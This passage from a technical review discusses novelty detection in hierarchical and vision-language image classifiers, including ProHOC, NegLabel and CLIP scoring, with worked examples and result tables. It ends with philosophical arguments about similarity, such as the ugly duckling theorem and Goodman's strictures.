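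The *flattened* design uses a single softmax over all the familiar classes plus one "novel" class for each internal node. It needs training examples for the novel classes, so Lee and colleagues made them from familiar photographs. One method relabels a random share of the photographs with ancestors of their original classes, so some beagles become examples of "novel dog". The other, called *leave-one-out*, temporarily removes part of the tree. If "beagle" is removed, a photograph of a beagle becomes an example of "novel dog", and if "dog" is removed, the same photograph becomes an example of "novel animal". The best system combined the designs by feeding the outputs of the top-down classifiers into a leave-one-out model.

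The ImageNet test used 1,000 familiar classes, 396 internal nodes and about 16,000 novel classes. Favouring the "novel" answers raises accuracy on novel inputs and lowers it on familiar ones, so the table compares the methods at the setting where each got 50% of familiar inputs right. It shows how often each then chose the correct node for a novel input. The DARTS result comes from an adapted version of the 2012 method.

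| Dataset | DARTS | Leave-one-out | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10.9% | 15.7% | 18.8% |
| Animals with Attributes 2 (40 familiar animals, 10 novel) | 36.8% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds (150 familiar species, 50 novel) | 40.4% | 40.8% | 43.3% |

Even after giving up half of the familiar inputs, the best system placed fewer than one in five novel ImageNet photographs correctly.

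Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, kept a classifier at each node but delayed the decision until their system had multiplied the probabilities along every path and picked the most probable leaf. The system then walked from the root towards that leaf, and if a node fell below its stopping threshold, it returned that node's parent. They tried one threshold for the whole tree and a separate threshold for each node, and set both kinds using only images from familiar classes.

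On a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, the version with a single threshold chose the correct node for 73% of novel inputs and 74% of familiar ones. These scores are far higher than the earlier results, but the test was easier. Of the 17 classes held out as novel, 15 came from whole branches near the top of the tree, so the correct answer was usually a very broad class. The system's wrong answers tended to be too specific for novel inputs and one level too broad for familiar ones.

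### How ProHOC chooses a node

A designer who has no novel examples can't easily tell whether a stopping threshold is right. ProHOC, the system by Wallin and colleagues, avoids these thresholds by giving every possible answer a probability. It works in five steps:

1. Train a separate network for each depth of the tree, using the same photographs but different labels. In the four-leaf tree, one network learns "dog" and "vehicle", and another learns "beagle", "husky", "car" and "truck".
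2. Add a "none of these" child to every internal node. Under "dog", it stands for a dog of an unlisted breed.
3. At each internal node, estimate the probability of each child, including the added one, on the assumption that the input belongs to that node.
4. Multiply these probabilities along the path from the root to get the probability of each final answer.
5. Choose the node with the smallest expected distance, in edges, from the correct one.

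The separate networks are meant to pick up different features. The network that distinguishes "dog" from "vehicle" might learn what all dogs have in common, while the breed network learns fur patterns and faces. The first network should then classify a whippet as a dog with high confidence, even when the breed network has low confidence about its breed.

Wallin and colleagues tested this idea by having networks name the broader class of each novel input at the correct depth of the hierarchy. Networks trained at that depth were right more often than a network trained on the leaf classes, whose probabilities were summed within each broader class. The advantage was large for aircraft (67.3% against 50.3%) but small for ImageNet classes (70.1% against 68.5%) and species (76.5% against 73.6%). Lang and colleagues had found that summing leaf probabilities worked better for birds from familiar classes.

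Step 3 is the difficult one because the training data contain no dogs of unlisted breeds. ProHOC's formula uses two signs of novelty. One is the probability that the breed network gives to classes outside "dog". The other is the *entropy* of the probabilities inside "dog", which measures how evenly they are spread.

Suppose the breed network gives a photograph 0.40 for "beagle", 0.35 for "husky" and 0.25 for everything else. The calculation at the "dog" node is:

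- The probability left over is 0.25.
- Rescaled to add up to one, the breed probabilities are 0.53 and 0.47. Their entropy is −(0.53 ln 0.53 + 0.47 ln 0.47) = 0.69, almost the maximum for two breeds.
- The novelty score is the sum, 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94.
- Dividing by the total of all three scores gives 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.40 + 0.35) = 0.56 for "unknown dog". "Beagle" gets 0.24 and "husky" 0.21.

These probabilities are conditional on the photograph showing a dog. If the network above gives "dog" 0.90, step 4 multiplies each by 0.90, which leaves 0.50 for "unknown dog", 0.21 for "beagle" and 0.19 for "husky". Suppose the remaining 0.10 goes to "truck". The expected distance is then 0.70 edges for the answer "dog", 1.27 for "beagle" and 1.50 for "object", so ProHOC answers "dog".

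The last step can produce a broad answer even when a familiar class is the most probable one. For example, a photograph that certainly shows a dog might start with probabilities of 0.75 for "beagle" and 0.25 for "husky". After the same calculation, the probabilities are 0.48 for "beagle", 0.36 for "unknown dog" and 0.16 for "husky". The expected distance is 0.68 edges for "beagle" but 0.64 for "dog", so the answer is "dog", whereas an ordinary classifier would have answered "beagle".

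ProHOC's formula also makes the answer depend on how many breeds the designer listed. If the network spreads its probability evenly over k breeds and gives none to other classes, the entropy is ln k, and "unknown dog" gets a probability of ln k / (1 + ln k). This is 41% with two breeds and 83% with 120, although the network is equally undecided in both cases.

### What ProHOC gains and loses

Wallin and colleagues tested ProHOC on SimpleHierImageNet (their redrawn ImageNet tree), the species in iNaturalist19 and the aircraft in FGVC-Aircraft. They removed classes at various depths of each tree and used images from those classes as novel inputs. An answer counts as correct only if it is the exact node, and each class has equal weight in the average.

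| Test | Familiar, leaf network | Familiar, ProHOC | Novel, stopping thresholds | Novel, ProHOC | Novel, correct depth given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleHierImageNet | 79.7% | 62.5% | 7.8% | 30.3% | 72.5% |
| iNaturalist19 | 72.4% | 57.7% | 8.4% | 35.6% | 75.9% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 84.7% | 78.0% | 14.4% | 22.7% | 67.6% |

A network that can answer only with leaf classes scores 0% on novel inputs by definition. The "stopping thresholds" column shows the system by Linderman and colleagues. It did much worse here than on its own test, even though Wallin and colleagues chose its thresholds to suit the test data.

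ProHOC improves accuracy on novel inputs but reduces it on familiar ones. On SimpleHierImageNet, it scores 30.3 points higher than the leaf network on novel inputs and 17.2 points lower on familiar ones. At these rates, ProHOC gives more exact answers overall only if novel inputs make up more than about 36% of the total. The break-even share is about 29% for iNaturalist19 and 23% for the aircraft. Wallin and colleagues' combined score weights novel and familiar inputs equally, which favours ProHOC more than a setting where novel inputs are rare would.

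According to Wallin and colleagues, ProHOC loses accuracy on familiar inputs mainly because it answers with an ancestor of the right class, such as "dog" for a beagle. Such an answer is still true, and Deng and colleagues would count it as correct, but exact accuracy counts it as an error.

When Wallin and colleagues gave ProHOC the depth of the correct answer, it chose the right node for about 70% of novel inputs (last column of the table). The networks therefore often recognise the broader class, but ProHOC can't reliably determine how far down the tree to go.

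Better features helped only partly. When Wallin and colleagues replaced the original networks with ones built on DINOv2, accuracy on SimpleHierImageNet rose from 62.5% to 81.5% for familiar inputs but only from 30.3% to 34.6% for novel ones. Accuracy on novel species rose more, from 35.6% to 49.6%. DINOv2's training data included all three datasets, with their novel classes, though without labels.

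In these tests, every novel input belonged somewhere below the root. When Wallin and colleagues added a "none of these" child to the root of the aircraft tree, the system rejected between 78% and 94% of images from three unrelated datasets. Its average accuracy on familiar and novel aircraft fell from 50.3% to 47.1%.

### Closer answers that are still wrong

ProHOC looks better when answers are scored by tree distance. For novel inputs on SimpleHierImageNet, the average distance between the answer and the correct node fell from 2.12 edges with the leaf network to 1.45 with ProHOC. It fell from 2.23 to 1.10 on iNaturalist19 and from 2.00 to 1.21 on the aircraft dataset. ProHOC still chose the wrong node for 64% to 77% of novel inputs.

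The average can fall this much because it drops when wrong answers are closer to the correct class, even if they are still wrong. Suppose the correct answer for ten photographs of whippets is "dog", in a tree where "dog" and "cat" are both under "animal". A leaf network labels five of them "beagle", which is one edge away, and five "tabby", which is three edges away, so its average distance is 2. Another system answers "dog" three times, "animal" four times and "beagle" three times. Its average is 0.7, although seven of its ten answers are wrong.

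Tree distance also gives "animal" and "beagle" the same penalty here, although a whippet is an animal and not a beagle. Wallin and colleagues therefore separated answers that were too broad from those that were too specific. In all three tests, the method often gave novel inputs a label exactly one level too specific, the error it was meant to prevent.

*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026), a later paper by the same team, reports that 59.2% of ProHOC's broad (internal-node) answers on iNaturalist19 named the correct node or one of its ancestors. The other 41% were false because they were too specific or on the wrong branch.

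ProHOC's confidence doesn't help to separate its correct broad answers from its incorrect ones. Its accuracy rises with its confidence when it answers with a leaf, but not when it answers with an internal node. The relationship reappears if the probability of "unknown dog" is added to the probabilities of all the listed breeds, which gives the probability that the input is some kind of dog. ProHOC's confidence that an input is a dog is therefore informative, even though its confidence that the breed is unlisted isn't. The researchers attribute the uninformative confidence to the difficulty of distinguishing novel inputs from familiar ones that the model is uncertain about.

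### Learning from unlabelled pictures

The same paper uses this result to train SemiHOC, a successor to ProHOC that learns from a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool of familiar and novel images. If the total probability under a node exceeds 95%, SemiHOC labels the image as belonging somewhere under that node, without specifying a breed or "unknown". It then trains on these labels.

Most of the correct labels appear early in this training. Later, the system starts to move novel images too far down the tree, giving them labels that are too specific. An image of an unseen dog breed might first get the label "dog" and many rounds later the label "beagle". SemiHOC therefore stops assigning new images to a node once the initial surge of assignments has subsided.

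With 20 labelled images per class, SemiHOC's average distance on iNaturalist19 was 0.69 edges, with familiar and novel inputs weighted equally. A model that used all the familiar labels but no unlabelled images reached 0.71. But SemiHOC's unlabelled training images included the same novel classes as the test, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a class missing from both its labelled and unlabelled images.

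Another method, State-FGOD (2025), trains one network to score every node of the tree. According to Wallin and colleagues, it combines the scores along each valid path and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax. They add that many such methods need a setting that balances accuracy on familiar inputs against accuracy on novel ones, and that a designer can't tune it well without labelled novel examples. ProHOC has no such setting, but its formula still fixes a balance. On SimpleHierImageNet, the full formula scores 62.5% on familiar inputs and 30.3% on novel ones, while a version that uses only the leftover probability, without the entropy, scores 67.8% and 19.2%.

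### What the tree determines

All these methods take the tree as given, and the tree determines which answers are available. If "beagle" is the only breed under "dog", every training photograph of a dog is also a photograph of a beagle, so a network cannot learn the difference. In such cases, Wallin and colleagues remove the "dog" node and attach "beagle" directly to the node above. Then the best available answer for a whippet is "animal". If the designer adds "husky", "dog" returns to the tree and "animal" becomes too broad an answer for the whippet.

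ProHOC also depends on siblings looking alike, and its results vary widely from node to node, even in the redrawn tree. For unseen songbirds, its answers were on average 0.34 edges from the correct node, "oscine bird". Wallin and colleagues suggest that songbirds are easy because they share a body shape, tail and beak, and the species differ in colour and pattern. The average distance from the correct node was 3.23 edges for unseen cats, where that node was "cat", and 3.52 edges for unseen kitchen appliances.

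The problem also occurs with a biological tree. The hardest node in iNaturalist19 was *Lysimachia*, a genus of flowering plants, at 2.66 edges. The familiar and unseen species in this genus have flowers of very different colours and shapes, so training a network on some of them does little to help it place another in the genus.

The choice of tree matters less if the system only has to flag novel inputs. Linderman and colleagues compared two WordNet trees, one with two levels and one deeper, with a tree based on visual features, which they derived from a trained network's weights. For each of their novelty scores, AUROC differed by at most about one point between the trees, and the visual tree had no advantage. They still call the hierarchy "a critical design choice" because its classes are the answers a user sees.

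### Species that have no name yet

Broader answers are especially useful for species that biologists have not yet described. Such a species has no name to put in a label set, but it still belongs to a family and an order. *TerraIncognita* (2025) tests whether large general-purpose AI models can identify an insect's order, family, genus and species from a picture. It includes known species with complete labels and novel ones whose labels usually stop at order or family. For most of the novel insects, the test can therefore check the family a model gives but not the genus.

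*Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) notes that hierarchical classifiers can learn from images labelled at different ranks. A photograph that an expert could identify only to family can still help train the upper levels of the tree. The paper also mentions an earlier insect classifier that combines a hierarchy with a detector for groups missing from its training data.

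*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the taxonomy to help detect unknown insects. It learns a separate boundary around each known species instead of treating everything unknown as one class, because an unknown species often resembles one known species in particular. It reaches a mean AUROC of 98.4% on insects from Central America. Lang and colleagues reported 75.3% for new insect species in familiar genera, but the two tests use different species, and CUBE also trains on pictures of additional species that stand in for unknown ones. A designer can collect such pictures only of species that someone has already identified.

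## When the label set is a list of words given at test time

A designer has to retrain an ordinary classifier to change its label set, but can give a vision-language model such as CLIP a new list of class names without retraining it.

CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying texts to give a picture and its matching text similar features. To classify a picture, the designer puts each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog". CLIP then computes the *cosine similarity* between the features of the picture and those of each sentence, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The class name whose sentence has the highest similarity is the answer.

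A class is still novel if it is missing from the list. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) state in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* that CLIP's own training data don't matter for the definition. If the list is "beagle, poodle, cat", a husky is novel even if CLIP trained on thousands of captioned huskies. A network trained only on the label "dog" doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a husky from a beagle. CLIP may have learned the difference from its captioned images, but a detector still has to use that knowledge.

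### One husky and two lists

Ming and colleagues propose a score called *maximum concept matching* (MCM). It is the maximum softmax probability with similarities in place of logits. For K names with similarities s₁ to s_K, the score is the largest value of

exp(s_i / τ) / [exp(s₁ / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ)],

where τ, the *temperature*, controls how much small differences count. A lower temperature magnifies them.

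Suppose a photograph of a husky has a similarity of 0.28 to "dog" and 0.22 to "cat". With a temperature of 0.01 and the list "dog, cat", the score is exp(28) / [exp(28) + exp(22)] = 0.998. If the designer replaces "dog" with two breeds, and the photograph has a similarity of 0.25 to "beagle", 0.245 to "poodle" and 0.22 to "cat", the score drops to 0.60. With the same CLIP model and a threshold of 0.90, the detector correctly accepts the husky when "dog" is on the list and correctly flags it when the two breeds replace "dog".

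The husky scores low because it resembles both breeds about equally. If its similarity to "poodle" were 0.20, it would score 0.95 and be accepted as a beagle. As with any softmax score, listing look-alike breeds also lowers the scores of familiar dogs.

The threshold doesn't carry over from one list to another either. Ming and colleagues use a temperature of 1 by default, whereas CLIP's own learned setting corresponds to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the husky scores 0.51 with "dog, cat" and 0.34 with "beagle, poodle, cat", barely above the lowest possible scores of 1/2 and 1/3. The scores are still useful for ranking pictures, because they are close to

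(1/K) × [1 + (highest similarity − average similarity) / τ],

so a picture ranks higher if one name fits much better than the rest. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes as familiar and iNaturalist plants as novel, this score had an FPR95 22.6 points lower than the highest similarity alone. But a threshold of 0.4 would accept everything under the two-name list. Ming and colleagues choose the threshold so that a high share of familiar pictures passes, usually 95%. A designer who changes the list can skip the training but still needs some familiar pictures to set the threshold again.

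### Adding words that stand for novelty

MCM compares a picture only with familiar names. CLIP might recognise a teapot easily, but it can't use the word "teapot" if the designer hasn't listed it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided Out-of-Distribution Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, therefore add a large set of *negative words* that stand for novelty. Their method, NegLabel, chooses the words in four steps:

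1. Take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet as candidates.
2. Use CLIP's text network to measure how far each candidate is from every familiar name.
3. For each candidate, sort these distances and take the one at the 5th percentile. With 1,000 familiar names, this is roughly the distance to the 50th nearest name.
4. Keep the 10,000 candidates for which this distance is largest.

The familiarity score is F / (F + N), where F is the sum of exp(s / τ) over the familiar names and N is the same sum over the negative words. NegLabel also splits the negative words into 100 groups and averages the scores, so that one accidental match has less effect on the result.

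Suppose the husky has a similarity of 0.21 to "tundra" and 0.30 to "husky". The table shows its score with each list, without the grouping.

| Familiar names | Negative words | Score | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| beagle, poodle, cat | tundra | 0.99 | flag |
| beagle, poodle, cat | tundra, husky | 0.01 | flag |
| dog, cat | tundra | 0.999 | accept |
| dog, cat | tundra, husky | 0.12 | accept |

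The word "husky" belongs among the negative words when the familiar names are other dog breeds, but it causes false alarms on huskies when "dog" is a familiar name. The designer has to choose both lists so that they agree on which classes are familiar.

NegLabel separates known from novel classes by distance in CLIP's text space. "Husky" is close to both "dog" and "beagle", so the selection rule would probably leave it out of the negative labels whether the list contains "dog" or individual breeds, and the detector would accept the husky either way. The scoring formula makes this more likely because it adds the scores for "beagle" and "poodle" together, whereas MCM flagged the husky because the two fitted about equally well. Jiang and colleagues chose the sum so that a husky from a listed class still gets a high score when CLIP confuses it with an Alaskan malamute, but the sum also makes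 an unlisted husky harder to detect as novel.

Their explanation of why negative words help leads to a similar conclusion. They treat each word as a yes-or-no test and count how many words match a picture. Suppose a familiar picture matches each word with a probability of 0.1% and a novel one with a probability of 0.3%. With 1,000 words, the familiar picture gets about 1 match and the novel one about 3, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.7, so the counts overlap a lot. With 10,000 words, the averages are 10 and 30 and the standard deviations are 3.2 and 5.5, so the counts overlap much less. But extra words help only if novel pictures match more often, and an unlisted breed may match "stapler" and "tundra" no more often than a beagle does.

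### How the choice of words changes the results

Jiang and colleagues tested NegLabel with ImageNet-1K as familiar and four novel test sets: iNaturalist plants, two collections of scenes and one of textures. The average AUROC was 94.2%, compared with 90.8% for MCM. It depended on how many words they used and where the words came from:

| Source of the words | Number used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
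| WordNet | 100 | 53.2% |
| WordNet | 1,000 | 91.6% |
| WordNet | 10,000 | 94.2% |
| WordNet | 50,000 | 92.7% |
| English Wikipedia titles | 10,000 | 88.2% |

The 100 words furthest from the familiar names were almost useless because they were just as far from the novel pictures. Choosing 100 words at random worked much better, at 90.3%. A set of 50,000 words includes many that are close to familiar names. The best number of words therefore depends on how far the novel classes are from the familiar ones, which a designer rarely knows in advance.

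Jiang and colleagues also tried adding the actual names of the novel test classes, an idea from earlier work. This raised the average AUROC to 96.9%. They note that a detector can't normally have this information, but suggest that designers who expect particular novel classes add the names of those classes by hand.

More recent methods use language models to propose the words, so the instructions given to those models set the boundary instead. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) prompts a multimodal model (one that accepts pictures and text) for categories that look like a "husky dog" but don't belong to the same "primary group". A model that follows this instruction won't suggest other dog breeds, so the method excludes siblings from the negative list by design. *NegAS* (2026), which applies negative words to finding objects within a picture, has a language model generate candidates and then uses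 CLIP to keep those with the lowest similarity to a familiar name.

*ClusterMine* (2025) selects even the familiar names automatically from a large collection of text, so the designer doesn't directly set their granularity at all.

### When a negative word is narrower than a familiar name

NegLabel filters out words close to familiar names, but some get through. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) reports that CSP, a successor to NegLabel, flagged a photograph of a daisy as novel, although daisy was a familiar class. The photograph was more similar to the negative words "blue-eyed african daisy" (0.348) and "african daisy" (0.342) than to "daisy" (0.319). With only these three names and a temperature of 0.01, the score is 0.03.

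They attribute the mistake partly to CLIP, which tends to score a picture as more similar to a specific name than to a general one. NegLabel's 5th-percentile rule may also contribute, because it can select a word that is very close to one familiar name as long as the word is far from nearly all the others. Jiang and colleagues ignore the nearest few names to keep a single unusual familiar class from distorting the selection.

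Ansari and colleagues removed the narrower words by using a language model to check whether each negative word was a subcategory of any of the ten most similar familiar names. This removed 307 words, or 3.6% of the list, including "tandoor" (a kind of stove) and "morchella" (a kind of mushroom). They had considered using WordNet's hierarchy but found it unreliable, since it places "african daisy" beside "daisy" and not below it. A further check removed 1,749 names of people, places and other entities, because CLIP had matched an image of the familiar class "beach" more closely with "costa rica" than with "beach".

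The subcategory check reduced average FPR95 only from 31.7% to 30.8%, so narrower words account for a small part of the total error, even though they cause striking individual mistakes.

Pictures that show several things were another source of false alarms. In one photograph, a familiar object, a bee, sits on a flower whose name is a negative word. The photograph's similarity was 0.302 to "bee" and 0.319 to "tickseed sunflower", but 0.344 to "bee and tickseed sunflower". Ansari and colleagues treat such a rise as evidence that the familiar object is present, and add a term to the score that rewards it. This brings the detector closer to the rule Bitterwolf and colleagues used for NINCO, which counts a picture as familiar if it contains any familiar object.

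### Results on siblings and other close classes

The high averages for these methods depend heavily on distant novel classes. Ansari and colleagues compared several methods on iNaturalist plants, which are mostly unlike anything in ImageNet-1K, and on NINCO, which contains many close relatives of ImageNet-1K classes. The figures are FPR95, so lower is better.

| Method | iNaturalist plants | NINCO |
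|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.2% | 79.3% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 68.7% |
| NegRefine | 1.5% | 62.0% |

Negative words almost eliminate the errors on plants, but on NINCO even the best of these methods accepts more than 60% of the novel pictures. A larger CLIP model does better, but the order of difficulty stays the same. *ClusterMine* used the highest similarity from such a model as the score and reported an AUROC of 84.0% on NINCO, the lowest of six test sets.

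*COOkeD* includes a more direct test of siblings. It holds out some classes from each of two datasets as novel, so the familiar and novel pictures come from the same source. One dataset has satellite pictures of 38 types of land or landmark, and the other has textures labeled with 47 descriptions. The table shows the AUROC of MCM and NegLabel with the same CLIP model. "Near" means the held-out classes in the top two rows, and NINCO and SSB-hard in the others. "Far" means unrelated datasets.

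| Familiar classes | Near, MCM | Near, NegLabel | Far, MCM | Far, NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 satellite classes | 71.9% | 65.9% | 86.8% | 98.5% |
| 23 textures | 61.8% | 55.0% | 86.9% | 90.7% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 84.6% | 86.1% | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 68.9% | 73.2% | 91.3% | 94.7% |

Adding negative words made detection worse on the held-out satellite and texture classes, including with the other two CLIP models in the comparison. We would expect this from NegLabel's selection rule and the sum in its formula. But on ImageNet, negative words improved detection of the near novel classes, perhaps because many of them are not siblings of a listed class.

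CLIP's weakness on unusual pictures is another possible cause. It correctly named only 70.1% of the familiar satellite pictures and 55.8% of the familiar textures. But its image features separate many of the siblings, so they are not the main problem. When *COOkeD* trained a linear classifier on those features using labelled pictures of the familiar classes, near AUROC rose from 72.5% to 96.3% for the satellite pictures and from 59.6% to 80.7% for the textures. Much of the information in the features is lost when the detector relies on written names.

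### Longer lists and finer names

The bottom two rows of the table use the same novel pictures with different lists. Lengthening the list from 200 to 1,000 familiar classes lowered near AUROC by 15.7 points for MCM and 12.9 for NegLabel. With more classes on the list, a novel picture is more likely to resemble one of them.

Jiang and colleagues found an even larger effect when they swapped the roles of two groups of ImageNet classes. With 10 classes as familiar and 100 as novel, NegLabel accepted 1.7% of the novel pictures at the usual setting. With the roles reversed, it accepted 40.2%. Ansari and colleagues later noticed that some pictures appeared in both groups, as "race car" in one and "sports car" in the other. They removed "race car" and reran the harder direction, but NegLabel still accepted more than half of the novel pictures.

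These experiments change which classes are familiar, not just how finely the list names them. A cleaner test would keep the familiar pictures the same, replace "beagle" and "poodle" with "dog", and reconsider which test pictures count as novel. The closest evidence comes from recognition studies. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2023) compared recognising a broad class in ImageNet pictures by its own name with recognising it by the combined scores of the narrower names below it. The models did better with moderately specific names than with broad ones. A designer who wants a detector to accept all dogs might therefore do better to list many breeds and combine their scores than to write "dog". But whether the detector accepts an unlisted breed would then depend on how closely that breed resembles the listed ones.

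Users who type in class names for an object detector also choose different levels of detail, and the detector's performance fluctuates as a result, according to a project at FBK, an Italian research foundation. The project uses a hierarchy of meanings to make the results more consistent.

Multimodal language models, which write an answer instead of comparing similarities, show a different pattern. *Finer* (2024) asked such models to name what a picture shows at three levels of detail. LLaVA-1.5 was right 96.9% of the time at the broadest level, 40.6% at the middle level and 1.6% at the finest. Asking it to reason step by step did not solve the problem. LLaVA-1.5 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The test measured naming, not novelty detection, though a model that can't tell breeds apart can hardly notice that one is unlisted. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained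 Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas, 2025) reports better results from asking the model a series of questions about the picture than from asking it for a name directly.

*Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition* (2026) combines the two kinds of model in a system for educational games. A version of CLIP compares the picture with the average features of each listed fine class. If the best similarity passes a threshold, the system gives that class's name. Otherwise, it gives a broader name from a multimodal language model. An unlisted breed could get the answer "dog", as in hierarchical novelty detection, but only if its similarity to every listed breed is below the threshold.

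### Novel classes that the model has already seen

CLIP's training pictures very likely included many of the classes that count as novel in these tests, such as common plants and household objects. OpenAI, which built CLIP, has not released the pictures, so outsiders can't count the overlap directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such models may have been trained on data relevant to the test, and that the negative words they use may include the names of novel test classes. They consider this fair when the collection of words is large enough.

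It is fair under the definition that Ming and colleagues use, because a class can be missing from the list and still be well known to CLIP. The results measure how well a detector separates listed things from unlisted ones that CLIP may already recognise. They are weaker evidence of how well it detects classes that are also new to CLIP. An undescribed insect species has no name in WordNet or in any caption, so a detector can flag it only if some other word, perhaps the name of a related insect, fits it better than the listed names do. NegLabel tends to leave out those words when the listed names are insects too.

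A novel class can be near a list of words when measured with one version of CLIP and further from the same list when measured with another. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) used three versions to rank test sets by their distance from the familiar classes. The versions largely agreed on the order when the paper compared pictures with pictures, but the distances were unstable across versions when it compared pictures with written class names. The paper therefore never relies on the comparison with class names alone.

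## Whether nearness lies in the world or in the chosen categories

The viceroy is two hops from the monarch but looks almost the same, so whether it counts as near novelty depends on the measure. A stronger claim is that no input is near or far until a person has chosen the categories. This combines three weaker claims: that people choose the cut-off between familiar and novel, that they choose the order of distances (which of two things is closer to a third), and that they choose the resemblances themselves. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

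### Counting shared properties

The best argument for the strong claim is a piece of counting. Take a beagle, a whippet and a truck, and treat each property as a group of the things that have it, so that "dog" is the group {beagle, whippet}. Each thing can be in a group or out of it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible groups:

- the empty group
- {beagle}, {whippet} and {truck}
- {beagle, whippet}, {beagle, truck} and {whippet, truck}
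- {beagle, whippet, truck}

The beagle and the whippet appear together in two groups, {beagle, whippet} and the group of all three. The beagle and the truck also appear together in two groups, as do the whippet and the truck. Anyone who measures similarity by counting shared properties with equal weight must conclude that a beagle is as similar to a truck as to a whippet.

The same holds for any number of things. A group that contains both members of a pair can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 things, so every pair shares 2^(n−2) groups. With ten things, every pair shares 256 groups. The number of groups that leave out both members is also 2^(n−2) for every pair, so counting shared absences doesn't help to tell pairs apart.

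Satosi Watanabe derived this result in 1969. People call it the *ugly duckling theorem*, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

One could reply that {beagle, truck} isn't a real property and should count for less. Suppose "dog" gets a weight of 5 and every other group a weight of 1. The beagle and the whippet then score 6, while the beagle and the truck still score 2. But giving the weight of 5 to {beagle, truck} instead, perhaps because both are in the garage, reverses the result. So the theorem shows that any useful measure of similarity must weight some groups more than others. It doesn't settle whether people have to invent those weights or can discover them.

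### Weights that change with the situation

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that the weights depend on who is comparing and why. His 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" contains the same count of shared properties and adds several everyday examples.

At an airport, a passer-by may sort luggage by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owners about its destination. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquids and a third holds a bright red one. The colourless liquids look most alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would group it with the plain water.

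Even things that differ in a single measurable quality can be ordered by similarity in more than one way. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, but it doesn't obviously sound more like the D.

Goodman compares similarity to motion, which also needs a frame of reference. But he thinks similarity is more problematic, because the word "similar" becomes redundant once someone names the respect in which two things are similar. "Similar in being dogs" means only that both are dogs. Likewise, "near novelty" is incomplete until someone names the measure, and then "two hops away" is enough.

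He also shows that similarity between every pair in a group isn't enough to make the group a class. Suppose one disc is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. The same thing can happen when a program groups unlabelled pictures by linking each one to its closest neighbours, as Fang and colleagues did. Each link can be sound even if the pictures in the group share no feature that would justify a single label.

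### One set of pictures, four sortings

*No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) introduces Clevr-4, a dataset of computer-generated scenes that each contain between one and ten objects. Each picture has a shape, a texture, a colour and a count, each with ten possible values. A program picked the four values independently, so knowing that a picture shows cubes doesn't help predict their colour or number. Anyone can therefore sort the same pictures into ten classes by shape, texture, colour or count. No sorting is more correct than the others, so the choice of how much weight to give each attribute is completely open.

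If a designer lists the cube among five familiar shapes but leaves green out of the five familiar colours, a picture of green cubes is familiar under the shape labels and novel under the colour labels. If the designer lists five familiar values for each of four attributes, half of the pictures are novel under any one label set. Any two label sets disagree about half of the pictures, and all four agree about only one in eight.

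Vaze and colleagues tested whether existing networks favour one of the sortings. They took features from networks trained on other pictures, used them to group the Clevr-4 pictures into ten clusters, and matched the clusters to the classes as well as possible. Random guessing would score about 10%.

| Network | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 11.6% | 98.1% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
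| CLIP | 12.4% | 78.7% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures) | 15.1% | 13.5% | 64.7% | 13.9% |

DINOv2 sorts the pictures almost perfectly by shape and hardly better than chance by any other attribute. No single clustering could score well on every attribute. If each cluster contains exactly one shape, it contains all ten colours in roughly equal shares, so even the best matching of clusters to colours is right for only about a tenth of the pictures.

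A few labels are enough to change how a network sorts pictures. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network from scratch, gave it labelled pictures from five of the ten classes, and had it find the other five among unlabelled pictures. Their method sorted 99.5% of the unlabelled pictures correctly by colour, 94.9% by shape, 75.5% by count and 69.8% by texture. A later method, *GET* (2024), which builds on CLIP, reached 90.0% on texture. *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses a version of Clevr-4 to test methods that receive the criterion in words, with separate prompts for each criterion.

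Earlier training can make new labels harder to learn. With another published method, a network that started from DINOv2 sorted 51.3% of the pictures correctly by count, compared with 67.6% for the small network with no earlier training. DINOv2's features already favour shape.

These experiments measured how well networks sort pictures, not how well they flag novel ones. But a detector that uses DINOv2's features would very likely flag a new shape in these scenes much more easily than a new colour, whichever the designer counted as novel.

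### Properties that come in bundles

Clevr-4 supports the strong claim because its attributes are independent by design. In most things outside a laboratory, attributes are correlated. An animal with feathers almost certainly has a beak and lays eggs, so sorting animals by any one of these features gives nearly the same groups.

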